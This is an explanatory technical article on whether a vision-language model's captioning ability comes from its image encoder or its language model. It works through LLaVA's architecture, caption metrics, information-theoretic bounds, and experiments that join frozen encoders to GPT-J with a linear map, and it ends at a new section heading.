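# Does a vision-language model's captioning ability come from its image encoder or its language model?

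## How an image becomes a caption, and what it means to credit one part

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph and an instruction to describe it, the model writes a caption, which may be one sentence or several paragraphs long. Most vision-language models combine an image encoder, which turns pixels into vectors (lists of numbers), with a language model, which continues text. The two are pretrained separately, and a small third network, the connector, joins them. Credit for a good caption may belong to the encoder, for what it extracted from the photograph, or to the language model, for building a plausible sentence from limited information.

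Much of the research on this question uses LLaVA, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), or its successor LLaVA-1.5. Both models' simple design makes it easy to follow a single photograph through them.

### From pixels to words

*Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015), the paper on a standard collection of captioned photographs, includes an image of a horse with a large load of hay and two people on top of it. LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), takes such a picture as input at 336 by 336 pixels. Its encoder, a vision transformer called CLIP ViT-L/14, divides the picture into 24 rows of 24 square patches, each 14 pixels wide, and produces one vector for each of the 576 patches.

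At first each vector reflects only the pixels of its own patch. The encoder's layers then apply attention, which updates the vector at each position using a weighted mixture of the vectors at other positions. The network computes the weights from the vectors themselves. After many layers, the vector for a patch of hay can also contain information about the horse. The encoder outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

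The language model works with longer vectors, of 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version, so the connector has to convert them. In the original LLaVA it is a single matrix $W$, which turns the encoder's output $Z_v$ into $H_v = W \cdot Z_v$; LLaVA-1.5 has a two-layer network instead. The vectors $H_v$ are the image tokens. They enter the language model alongside the vectors for the words of the instruction. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole model as a composition of functions:

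$$\mathrm{VLM}(x,\sigma) = \mathrm{LM}\big(\mathrm{FLAT}(\mathrm{CONN}(\psi(x)),\ \phi(\sigma))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\psi$ the encoder, $\sigma$ the text, $\phi$ the step that turns text into vectors, and FLAT the step that puts the image and text vectors into one sequence.

The language model, Vicuna, then computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. Suppose it has written "a horse carrying a large load of". The next token depends on both the 576 image tokens and those seven words. Either alone would make "hay" likely, so it is hard to tell how much credit the image encoder or the language model deserves for it.

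Among other designs, the connector in Idefics2 compresses 576 vectors into 64 image tokens, and the one in Qwen2.5-VL merges them into 144. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) describes some recent models, including Gemma 4 12B, that have no pretrained encoder and feed pixel patches to the language model through a light embedding layer.

### What each part learns, and from what

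Training on captions minimises the model's surprise at the human caption, token by token. With $y_t$ for the caption's tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x_{\text{img}})$$

where $y_{<t}$ covers the instruction and the earlier part of the caption, and the sum runs over caption tokens only. Nothing in this formula distinguishes a token that the model predicted from the image from one that it predicted from the preceding words.

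LLaVA's training has two stages. In the first, Liu and colleagues trained only the connector, using 595,000 image-caption pairs. In the second, they trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning exercises. The encoder stayed frozen throughout. LLaVA-1.5 has the same two stages, with 558,000 and 665,000 samples.

So LLaVA's training added nothing to what its encoder can do. The language model is harder to credit because the second stage trained it on image tokens, so its abilities now combine what it learned from text with what it learned from those tokens. It also learned to describe scenes partly from another language model's writing, since a text-only GPT-4 wrote the second-stage samples from human captions and object positions, without access to the images. Experiments that train only the connector avoid this mixture,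 which is why they are so important to the debate.

How the encoder was trained also matters. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) compares encoders of about the same size that were trained with different amounts of language, and it covers the three main kinds of pretraining.

In classification pretraining, the encoder learns to predict one label per image from a fixed list, such as the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k. For the photograph above, a label like "horse cart" would be fully correct. The objective does not reward the encoder for representing the hay or the number of people, but it does not force the encoder to discard that information either.

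Contrastive pretraining uses free text instead of a fixed list of labels. CLIP, the model in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned from 400 million image-text pairs. Training pulls an image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and pushes it away from those of other captions, which rewards encoding any detail that helps to tell captions apart. LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, so it had already learned a great deal from language before it was connected to a language model. Comparing the encoder with the language model therefore doesn't separate the contribution of vision from that of language.

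In self-supervised pretraining, an image encoder learns from images alone. A masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden patches, while DINOv2 learned from 142 million unlabelled images by training one network to match another's output. If a language model can describe a photograph using vectors from such an encoder, the encoder learned to produce useful vectors without captions or labels.

### How captions get their scores

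Most captioning results below are CIDEr scores, which measure how closely a caption matches the consensus of several human captions (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014). The metric counts sequences of one to four words and gives less weight to those that are common across the dataset, so "hay" counts for more than "sitting on". It then averages the cosine similarity between the candidate's weighted counts and those of each reference. As a human baseline, Chen and colleagues scored one extra human caption per image against five others, using CIDEr-D, a variant that is harder to game. The human captions scored 0.854, or about 85 when multiplied by 100, as in most papers. Many captioning models exceed this figure, but that does not make them better than people at describing pictures, because a model trained on such captions can come closer to the typical wording than any one person does.

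CIDEr thus partly measures style. *MAGMA* (Eichenberg, Black and colleagues, 2021) tested a model built around a frozen language model with small trainable modules inside it. Starting the caption with "A picture of" raised the model's CIDEr score on COCO from 7.5 to 57.1, though the weights and photographs were the same. An experimenter who swapped the language model and saw a jump of that size could easily mistake a change in phrasing for a change in what the model extracts from images.

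*CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) rates a caption without reference captions. It passes the image and the caption through CLIP and computes $2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(c, v), 0)$, where $c$ is the caption vector and $v$ is the image vector. On short descriptions of photographs, this score agreed with human ratings better than CIDEr did. However, it may be biased in a comparison of image encoders if one of them is related to CLIP.

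CIDEr and CLIPScore rank models poorly on long captions. In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) collected more than 6,000 human judgements comparing pairs of detailed descriptions, written by 14 models and by people, and checked whether automatic scores ranked the models in the same order. The rank correlation was −0.279 for CIDEr and −0.574 for CLIPScore, so both tended to favour the models that people liked less. GPT-4o as a judge reached 0.930. Results on one-sentence COCO captions and on paragraph-long descriptions should therefore be interpreted separately, even when both are called captioning.

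### Three claims in one sentence

"The captioning ability comes from the encoder" can mean at least three things.

Crediting the encoder with captioning ability can mean that its vectors contain the necessary information, so that they differ according to whether an image shows two people or three sitting on hay. It can also mean that the encoder puts this information in a form the next network can use. A third meaning is that the encoder is responsible for the fluency of the sentence and the sensible choice of what to mention. Few people would claim this of the encoder, but these qualities raise caption scores, so they still affect the comparison.

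One of these claims can be true of a model while another is false. Liu and colleagues give a small example from question answering. After the first stage of training, with the language model still unchanged, they asked for the colour of a man's shirt and the model replied with a full sentence. When they added an instruction to use a single word or phrase, it replied "Yellow." The colour came through the image tokens both times, and the prompt's wording determined the form of the answer.

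An ablation removes or disables part of a model to see what changes. LLaVA cannot describe the photograph without its encoder, or describe anything without its language model. Ablating a whole part therefore shows that the part is necessary, but not how much of the credit it deserves. Percentages of credit would make sense only if the parts' contributions added up, and here they behave more like factors in a product. An experiment can measure an encoder's contribution only relative to another encoder's, by comparing how good the captions are with each one while the rest of the model stays the same.

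### What the image tokens allow, and why that settles little

One argument seems to decide the matter in the encoder's favour. Let $Y$ be a fact about the scene, such as the number of people on the hay, and let $X$ be the image, $Z$ the encoder's vectors, $H$ the image tokens and $C$ the caption. Suppose that the caption depends on the image only through the image tokens. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then gives

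$$I(Y;C) \le I(Y;H) \le I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. No step can add information about the scene. In concrete terms, if two photographs produced identical image tokens, the language model would assign the same probabilities to every caption for both, however capable it was.

The condition holds for captioning in LLaVA with a fixed instruction, but it often fails in question answering because the question also carries information about the image. From "How many people are sitting on the hay?", a model can infer that the image contains people and hay. In such cases, the bound applies to the image tokens and the question together.

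Even where it holds, the bound is very loose. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 values, the encoder's output has 589,824 and the connector's has more than two million, so the sizes alone don't force a loss of information. If the connector is a matrix with linearly independent columns, it can be undone exactly. Li and colleagues found that connectors rearrange the encoder's vectors considerably, changing 40 to 60 per cent of an image's nearest neighbours in LLaVA and Idefics2 and about 90 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL. But they note that this may be a discrepancy between representations and not a true loss. Their retrieval test on photographs of birds supports that caution. After the connector, the share of searches with a correct match in the top five fell from 21.8 to 17.2 per cent for LLaVA but rose from 11.7 to 26.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL, whose neighbours had changed most.

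An untrained encoder makes the problem plainest. *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) reports that images can be rebuilt from the features of a convolutional network with random weights, and with higher quality than from a pretrained one, which may have discarded what classification does not need. By the standard of information held, the random network wins. Yet its vectors may give a language model nothing that it can put into words. ("Untrained" does not mean worthless for every purpose: *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found surprisingly good classification of small images with almost untrained networks.)

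What matters for a caption is usable information, and there is an exact definition of it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader of the data is able to apply. They define the information from $X$ to $Y$ as the improvement in the best available prediction:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

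The first term is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ achieves without $X$, and the second is the lowest with it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the difference is ordinary mutual information. If it does not, processing $X$ can increase the difference. Their example is an encrypted message, which has all the information of the plain text but doesn't help a reader who cannot decrypt it. Decryption makes that information usable without adding to it. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about learned features, which can only make existing information easier to use.

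An encoder can therefore lose information and still be the reason that a caption is possible. The definition also implies that whether information is usable depends on the system that receives it. That system could be a linear probe, which is a small classifier trained on a network's internal vectors, or a frozen language model behind a connector. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, built 210 models from 70 encoders and three language models with LLaVA's two-stage recipe. The encoders' linear-probe scores had a rank correlation of only 0.48 to 0.59 with the finished models' average scores over 11 benchmarks. Those benchmarks mix captioning with question answering and text recognition, so the correlation is not about captions alone, but it suggests that a language model may not use everything a probe can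 extract.

For captions, Ge and colleagues come close to measuring usable information directly. They trained two language models of 323 million parameters from scratch. One received images through a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder (a contrastive relative of CLIP), and the other received raw image patches through a linear layer. They computed the loss on captions under three conditions.

| Image given to the model | Loss without encoder | Loss with frozen SigLIP 2 |
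|---|---|---|
| Uniform grey | 3.29 | 3.61 |
| Real image, patches shuffled | 2.84 | 2.85 |
| Real image | 2.61 | 2.12 |

The losses are in nats per token, and lower is better. The encoder has no advantage when the patches are in random order, so its net benefit in this setting comes from how the parts of the picture are arranged. The benefit also seems to depend on the pretrained weights. In a smaller model trained on 8 billion tokens, the same encoder architecture, started from random weights and trained along with the rest, extracted no more from caption images than the linear layer did. These models did not include a pretrained language model, so they are limited evidence about LLaVA.

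The grey-image row is a blind baseline, the score that a model reaches when the image is missing or blank. Measuring improvement from this baseline can overstate what the encoder contributes. The drop from grey to real images is 0.68 nats without the encoder and 1.49 with it, a difference of 0.81. But 0.32 of that difference arises because the model with the encoder has come to depend on pictures and does worse on a blank image. Only the remaining 0.49 comes from better prediction of captions for real images.

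### What "reasoning over image tokens" could mean

People who credit the language model often say that the encoder supplies raw material and the language model reasons about what is going on. "Reasoning" here covers three rather different processes.

The simplest case is reading off, where the image token at the horse's head already lies close to the language model's representation of "horse". Writing the word then takes little more than a lookup, and most of the processing happened earlier.

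The language model might also combine content across tokens. The fact that two people are *on* the hay is a relation between regions of the image, and perhaps no single token contains it. If so, the language model's attention has to combine information from several tokens. But the encoder also has attention, and may have combined that information before it reached the connector, in which case the caption would read the same.

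The language model might also infer something that the encoder did not explicitly represent. For example, it can guess that a scene is a farm from a horse and a load of hay. This is consistent with the information bound because horses and hay are statistically related to farms, so the tokens already carried information about the setting. The language model used its knowledge from text to put that information into words. The same process improves the caption when the guess is right, but when the guess is wrong it produces a hallucination, a confident mention of something that is not in the picture. A good score on ordinary photographs doesn't show whether the model guessed a detail this way or perceived it accurately.

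### Which experiment tests which claim

Besides swaps, probes and blind baselines, researchers study this question with attention knockout and lenses. Attention knockout stops chosen tokens from attending to others in chosen layers. Lenses let researchers describe an internal vector by the words or phrases whose vectors it most resembles.

| Experiment | Claim it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
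| Join frozen models with a linear map | The encoder's vectors are usable by a language model that knows only text | If it fails, whether the information is absent or in the wrong form |
| Swap the encoder | Captions depend on what the encoder holds or makes usable | Which of the two |
| Swap the language model | Captions depend on how the language model uses or words the content | Whether a higher score means better content or more typical phrasing |
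| Withhold the image | The language model can produce part of the caption by guessing | Which words it guesses when the image is present |
| Probe each stage | A stage holds a given fact in an extractable form | Whether the language model uses it |
| Block attention | Content from different patches comes together in a given network | Whether other routes could do the same work |
| Apply a lens | Image tokens resemble words at a given layer | Whether the resemblance affects the caption |

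In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) joined each of three encoders to each of three frozen language models and trained only the connectors. A GPT-4o-based judge gave the captions an average of 6.8 out of 10 with the two contrastive encoders, CLIP and SigLIP, and 4.4 with DINOv2. Since every encoder was paired with the same three language models, the gap must come from the encoders' side. Krojer and colleagues think the likely cause is that DINOv2 was trained without language. Its vectors may hold less of what captions mention, or they may hold it in a form that the connector could not convert, and the caption scores fit both explanations.

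## Joining a frozen encoder to a frozen language model with one linear map

When the encoder and language model are both frozen, a caption can draw only on what each had already learned and what the connector between them learns. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) limited the connector to a single linear map and attached several encoders to the same language model. The captions ranged from nearly useless to fairly good, depending on the encoder.

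### Frozen, ClipCap and MAGMA

Three models from 2021 led up to this experiment, and each involved training more than a linear map.

In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) built a model called Frozen from a 7-billion-parameter language model and a convolutional image encoder, NF-ResNet-50. They kept the language model's weights fixed and trained the encoder from scratch on Conceptual Captions, about three million image-caption pairs from the web. The error in each predicted caption passed back through the language model to the encoder, which learned to produce the two image tokens that made the correct caption most likely. So a language model trained only on text can take in images as vectors. But Frozen's encoder was trained through the language model, so the result doesn't show whether an encoder trained for some other purpose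 would produce vectors that a language model could use.

Frozen also gives an example of what the language model adds to question answering. In a hand-picked case, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues showed the model a picture of an aeroplane and asked who invented it, and the model named the Wright brothers. The encoder supplied the information that the picture showed an aeroplane, but the inventors' names must have come from the language model's text training, because Conceptual Captions replaces proper names with general words such as "person".

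Mokady, Hertz and Bermano (2021), in *ClipCap*, froze both CLIP and the language model GPT-2 and trained only a connector between them, using COCO captions. With a small transformer as the connector, the model reached a CIDEr score of 113.1 on COCO, slightly more than the 109.8 it reached when they also tuned GPT-2. With a simpler connector that had one hidden layer, freezing GPT-2 lowered the score from 108.4 to 92.4. The score therefore depended heavily on the connector when GPT-2 was frozen. When Mokady and colleagues looked up the vocabulary item nearest to each image token, they found relevant words such as "motorcycle" if GPT-2 had been tuned and gibberish if it had been frozen. Many of the unreadable tokens were the same for different images. The connector apparently learned, in part, a fixed prompt that steers GPT-2 towards writing captions, whatever the picture.

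MAGMA is the closest precedent for the later experiment. Eichenberg and colleagues combined CLIP with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model. They tuned CLIP and inserted small trainable modules called adapters into GPT-J. Connectors more elaborate than a linear map did not improve results. Without adapters, the model scored 36.7 on COCO, while six adapter designs scored between 33.4 and 46.3.

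### One matrix between two frozen networks

Merullo and colleagues dropped the adapters and stopped tuning the encoder. As in the original LLaVA, the connector multiplies each of the encoder's vectors by the same matrix $W$, and the resulting image tokens enter the language model before the text. NF-ResNet50 gives only one vector per image, so its linear map turns that vector into two tokens. For CLIP, $W$ has about 12.6 million weights, compared with GPT-J's 6 billion. Merullo and colleagues trained $W$ to predict captions from Conceptual Captions for 15,000 steps of 2,048 examples each, or roughly ten passes through the data.

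A linear map can rotate, stretch or discard directions in the encoder's space. It cannot combine information from different patches, and it cannot compute anything like "striped and horse-shaped, therefore zebra" unless the encoder's vectors already have a direction for that. GPT-J can do both kinds of processing on the mapped vectors because it is a deep network.

The encoders differ in how much language their pretraining involved. BEIT-Large, a transformer, learned without labels by predicting hidden parts of images. NF-ResNet50 learned to predict ImageNet-1k labels, and CLIP (here a convolutional version, RN50x16) learned from full captions. Merullo and colleagues also tested a BEIT further trained to classify images, and encoders with random weights. They scored the captions on COCO and on NoCaps, which includes many objects outside COCO's 80 labelled categories. Each caption began with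 the prompt "A picture of".

| Encoder (frozen) | Pretraining | Image tokens | CIDEr-D, NoCaps | CIDEr-D, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF-ResNet50, random | None | 2 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| BEIT, random | None | 196 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| BEIT | Self-supervised, ImageNet-22k | 196 | 18.9 | 22.3 |
| NF-ResNet50 | Classification, ImageNet-1k | 2 | 28.5 | 36.2 |
| BEIT, fine-tuned | Self-supervised, then classification, ImageNet-22k | 196 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
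| CLIP RN50x16 | Contrastive, image-text pairs | 144 | 43.9 | 54.9 |

The random encoders serve as a control. With them, the map can still learn to make GPT-J write text that sounds like a caption, so a score of about 5 is roughly what a model can get from style and lucky guesses. Random BEIT gives GPT-J 196 vectors per image, which probably retain a lot of information about the pixels, as image reconstructions from other untrained networks suggest. That information hardly helps with captioning because neither a linear map nor GPT-J can use it.

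GPT-J is the same in every row, so its knowledge and fluency cannot explain why one row scores higher than another. The encoder and the number of tokens it supplies determine what content reaches the language model. GPT-J had never received an image before the experiment, but given the right vectors, it can name and describe what is in a picture using only what it learned from text.

The encoders differ mostly in their scores for objects. Merullo and colleagues broke the COCO results down with SPICE, a metric that compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in the reference captions. The object scores, out of 100, were 4.9 for random NF-ResNet50, 14.1 for BEIT, 20.2 for trained NF-ResNet50 and 25.1 for CLIP. For relations, such as one thing being on top of another, even CLIP scored only 1.8. These captions therefore give little evidence about which network would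 infer that the two people are *on* the hay.

The absolute scores should also be interpreted with care. ClipCap's CIDEr score of 113.1 on COCO is about twice the 54.9 for CLIP with a linear map, although both models join a CLIP encoder to a frozen language model. ClipCap had a more powerful connector, but it was also trained on COCO captions, and CIDEr gives higher scores to captions with similar wording.

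### Training more of the model

Merullo and colleagues also tuned more than the linear map in some models. When they tuned NF-ResNet50 along with the map, following Frozen, the model scored 27.3 on NoCaps and 35.3 on COCO, slightly worse than with the frozen encoder. Their version of MAGMA, with a tuned CLIP and adapters in GPT-J, scored 38.7 and 47.5, while CLIP with only the linear map trained scored 43.9 and 54.9.

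Tuning the language model may still improve captions. Merullo and colleagues used one set of training settings, mostly taken from MAGMA, and other experiments found gains from tuning. On Conceptual Captions, ClipCap scored 87.3 with a tuned GPT-2 and 71.8 with a frozen one, and the best of MAGMA's adapter designs added nearly ten points on COCO. Evaluation details also matter. The released MAGMA model scored 16.9 on NoCaps in Merullo and colleagues' tests, although Eichenberg and colleagues had reported scores above 50 for their final models. The safer conclusion is that GPT-J can produce decent captions without being changed.

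The frozen versions are also more informative for assigning credit. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another. When they fine-tuned the whole combination, it could perform similarly whether the front half was trained or random. If the rest of the network is free enough to change during training, it can make up for a front half that contributes nothing.

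### The right animal, or a similar one

Captions of animal photographs are easier to score than most, because a good one almost always names the animal. Merullo and colleagues generated captions for about 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The captions named the right animal 59 per cent of the time with CLIP as the encoder, 43 per cent with NF-ResNet50, 13 per cent with BEIT and 0.4 per cent with a randomly initialised NF-ResNet50. With BEIT, the captions named the animal in 85 per cent of horse photographs, 16 per cent of giraffe photographs and none of the raccoon photographs.

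The scoring probably understates the performance of all the trained encoders. Six kinds of animal scored zero with every encoder, and all six have two-word names, such as "polar bear" and "Siamese cat". The scoring program split captions into single words, so it would have missed these names even in a perfect caption.

When a caption did not name the right animal, Merullo and colleagues first measured how close it came with Wu-Palmer similarity, which depends on how near two words are in WordNet's hierarchy of categories. The average was about 0.8 for BEIT, NF-ResNet50 and CLIP, which they took as a sign that BEIT conveys the general kind of animal. However, an animal picked at random from the list scores 0.76, because nearly all of the 50 animals are mammals and so almost any wrong answer is close by this measure.

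A second measure gives BEIT better support. The dataset lists 85 properties, such as stripes, claws or living in the jungle, and Merullo and colleagues checked how well the properties of the animals mentioned in captions matched those of the animal in the image. The average precision was 0.71 for animals picked at random, 0.74 with the random encoder, 0.89 with BEIT, 0.96 with NF-ResNet50 and 0.98 with CLIP. These averages include correct captions, which helps CLIP and NF-ResNet50 most. But BEIT's captions were right only 13 per cent of the time, so most of its advantage over chance must come from wrong animals that resemble the right ones. A plot of the encoders' vectors also supports this. BEIT's vectors group most clearly by traits such as living in water, whereas those of NF-ResNet50 and CLIP form tight clusters for each kind of animal.

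BEIT's vectors gave GPT-J enough information to identify roughly what sort of animal was in the picture, but usually not which one. Either BEIT did not represent the exact kind, or it did so in a form that the linear map could not pass on. To test which was true, Merullo and colleagues trained linear probes to identify objects directly from the encoders' vectors. On COCO photographs, the probes did worse with BEIT than with NF-ResNet50 or CLIP, though far better than with a random encoder. This suggests that the weakness was mainly in BEIT's vectors rather than in the join to GPT-J. However, neither a linear probe nor a linear map would find categories that BEIT encoded in a more complicated way. On the tiny images of the CIFAR-100 dataset, the probes did better with BEIT than with NF-ResNet50, reaching average F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.57 and 0.47 respectively.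 Merullo and colleagues think that BEIT may simply handle blurry pictures better.

### Answering questions

The same models did much less well at answering questions about images, which they had not been trained to do. On the VQA2 benchmark, with no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 20.6 per cent of questions correctly without an image. It reached 25.3 per cent with a random encoder, 24.9 with BEIT, 27.6 with NF-ResNet50 and 33.3 with CLIP. The random encoder's gain of almost five points cannot come from learned visual features. Perhaps the trained map acts as a general prompt, as in ClipCap. If so, a blind baseline that leaves out the image tokens is too easy to beat. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues had avoided this problem with Frozen by training a blind version on blacked-out images, which scored 26.2 per cent against 29.5 for Frozen itself.

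With four worked examples in the prompt, BEIT scored below the blind baseline. Merullo and colleagues suggest that its vectors match poorly with the categories that words express. Their breakdown by the opening words of the question adds a complication. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the question types.

| Question type, four examples | No image | Random NF-ResNet50 | BEIT | NF-ResNet50 | CLIP |
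|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 37.0 | 37.4 | 31.7 | 39.2 | 40.3 |
| "What animal is" | 10.2 | 10.8 | 16.8 | 28.6 | 63.6 |
| "What sport is" | 22.0 | 24.9 | 36.6 | 36.7 | 67.6 |
| "What room is" | 15.0 | 19.9 | 24.0 | 39.3 | 65.9 |
| "How many" | 33.6 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 34.8 | 23.3 |
| "Is this" | 62.4 | 64.2 | 57.7 | 63.7 | 57.1 |

CLIP leads the blind baseline by only about three points overall, but by more than 50 points on questions about animals and rooms. It does worse than the baseline on counting and yes-or-no questions. BEIT shows a weaker version of the same pattern, and beats the baseline at naming animals, sports and rooms. Useful visual content therefore reached GPT-J even from BEIT, though the overall score doesn't show it.

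The length of the input may explain the losses. A prompt with four examples contains five images, which take up 980 tokens with BEIT, 720 with CLIP and only 10 with NF-ResNet50. Hundreds of unfamiliar vectors could easily disrupt GPT-J's handling of the question-and-answer format. Merullo and colleagues' version of MAGMA uses as many tokens per image as CLIP (144), but with its adapters it scored 65.8 per cent on "Is this" questions and 32.0 on "How many". If this explanation is right, part of what looks like a failure of the encoder occurs because the frozen language model can't cope with so many image tokens.

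### What else differed between the encoders

Merullo and colleagues did not control the number of image tokens because that would have taken too much computing time. They argue that it should matter little, since Frozen worked about equally well with one, two or four tokens. But the encoders they compared ranged from 2 to 196 tokens, and ClipCap's captions improved with more tokens when GPT-2 stayed frozen. Eichenberg and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own comparison of encoders. The number of tokens does not explain BEIT's low captioning score well, since BEIT had the most tokens and still scored below NF-ResNet50, which had two. It could explain some of CLIP's lead over NF-ResNet50.

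The encoders also differed in architecture and size, which can affect captioning scores. In MAGMA, Eichenberg and colleagues tried three versions of CLIP, all with contrastive pretraining, and CIDEr on COCO ranged from 27.2 with a vision transformer to 41.9 with one of the convolutional networks. That difference of nearly 15 points makes it risky to attribute the whole 18.7-point gap between CLIP and NF-ResNet50 to CLIP's training on captions.

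The two encoders trained on class labels also performed differently. NF-ResNet50, trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1k, scored 28.5 on NoCaps, while the fine-tuned BEIT, trained on the roughly 22,000 categories of ImageNet-22k, scored 45.3. The labels may not account for the whole gap, because the encoders also differ in architecture, number of tokens and BEIT's earlier self-supervised training. The most controlled comparison in the experiment is between BEIT before and after fine-tuning. The architecture, image collection and 196 tokens stayed the same, and the NoCaps score rose from 18.9 to 45.3. Training on labels therefore made BEIT's vectors far more useful to a language model that was not involved in that training.

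CLIPScore may also favour CLIP, since it relies on a CLIP model. On NoCaps, CLIP scored higher than the fine-tuned BEIT by CLIPScore, 74.7 to 73.0, but lower by CIDEr, 43.9 to 45.3. Such a bias would not affect the order of BEIT and NF-ResNet50, which is the same by both metrics.

Finally, some of a caption's content may not come from the image, an effect Merullo and colleagues call "LM runoff". If the encoder conveys a beach, GPT-J may add someone building a sandcastle, and the caption gets credit if the image happens to show one. They consider the problem limited but accept that its full extent is impossible to know. Using the same language model with every encoder does not cancel the effect, because GPT-J can predict the rest of a scene better when the first object is right. An encoder that recognises more objects would then get credit for both those objects and the correct predictions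 they prompt.

### Whether the two networks share concepts

Merullo and colleagues conclude that vision models and language models learn concepts with a similar structure, so a linear map is enough to get from one to the other. This is a stronger claim than that GPT-J can use the encoders' vectors. If they are right, "horse" would have much the same position relative to other animals in BEIT as in GPT-J.

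Their method is a form of model stitching, which Bansal and colleagues define precisely. Let $f$ be the front part of one network, $g$ the later layers of another, and $\mathcal{S}$ a family of simple maps. The stitched loss is the lowest that any of these maps achieves:

$$L_{\text{stitched}} = \min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \, L(g \circ s \circ f)$$

The stitching penalty is this loss minus the intact second network's loss. If the penalty is close to zero, $f$ can replace that network's own early layers. GPT-J has no image-reading layers, so Merullo and colleagues had no intact network's loss to compare against. They could rank encoders but not measure how far even the best one was from a perfect fit.

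A low penalty would not have settled the question anyway. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that a late layer of one small image classifier could often replace a much earlier layer of another with little loss of accuracy. They suspect that the map produces vectors that differ from those the second network normally receives but happen to give the same answers. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, reported more extreme cases. They trained one network to recognise plain patches of colour and stitched it to the later layers of another that recognises handwritten digits. The combination sorted the colours with 100 per cent accuracy, because the map only had to turn each colour into a vector that the second network classified as the digit assigned to that colour. The method even worked with artificial clusters of random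 noise in place of the first network.

Simple algebra explains why a linear map can do this. Suppose the encoder represents $n$ concepts by linearly independent average vectors, the columns of a matrix $M$, and let the columns of $T$ be any targets at all in the language model's space. Then

$$W = T M^{+}, \qquad M^{+} = (M^\top M)^{-1} M^\top$$

gives $WM = T$ exactly. CLIP's vectors have 3,072 dimensions, so a matrix could in principle send up to 3,072 concepts to arbitrary places, whether or not "horse" is near "zebra" in either network. For this to work, the encoder must group pictures of the same thing together, which random encoders do not do. It need not arrange the groups as a language model does. Captioning is harder to satisfy by arbitrary matching than sorting ten colours, since captions contain thousands of different words in new combinations. Still, the captions alone cannot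 establish a shared structure.

A better test would fit the map on some concepts and try it on others. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, ran one. They averaged each vision model's vectors over many pictures of a concept and each language model's vectors over many sentences that mention it. Then they looked for the best match between the image vectors $A$ and the word vectors $B$:

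$$\min_{R} \lVert RA - B \rVert_F \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^\top R = I$$

Under this condition, $R$ can rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it, so distances and angles between concepts stay the same. They fitted $R$ on 70 per cent of the concepts and tested it on the other 30, with 79,059 words and phrases as possible answers. For the best pairs of models, a correct name was among the 100 nearest answers for about 64 per cent of the test concepts, compared with about 0.1 per cent for scrambled word vectors. Larger language models matched the vision models more closely.

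These results support the idea that vision and language models share some rough structure. The correct answer was among the ten nearest at most about one time in five. ResNets trained on class labels did best, and masked autoencoders, which learn from images alone, did worst. The order was similar for captions. Li and colleagues also used averages over many images, while a caption describes a single photograph.

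Direct comparisons of vision and language models give less consistent results. In their appendix, Merullo and colleagues compared the similarities among ten kinds of animal in each encoder with those in GPT-J, and found very low correlations. They doubted the measure because it also made BEIT look unusually similar to a random network. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that separately trained vision and language models do converge on common meanings, in ways that match human judgements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) narrows that claim. It corrects similarity scores for the effects of network width and depth across 204 pairs of vision and language models. With this correction, the apparent growth in overall similarity among larger models largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are nearest neighbours remained. Two networks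 might therefore both place horses closest to zebras but arrange animals overall quite differently.

How researchers train the map also affects what they can conclude. Merullo and colleagues trained theirs on the final task, but *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) favours training the map to reproduce the receiving network's own vectors when the goal is to measure similarity. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), two representations are functionally similar for a task only if a good map exists in each direction. Merullo and colleagues mapped only from images to text, and an encoder could map well in that direction while also holding a great deal of information about the image that has no counterpart in GPT-J.

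## Changing what the encoder was trained on: class labels, captions or images alone

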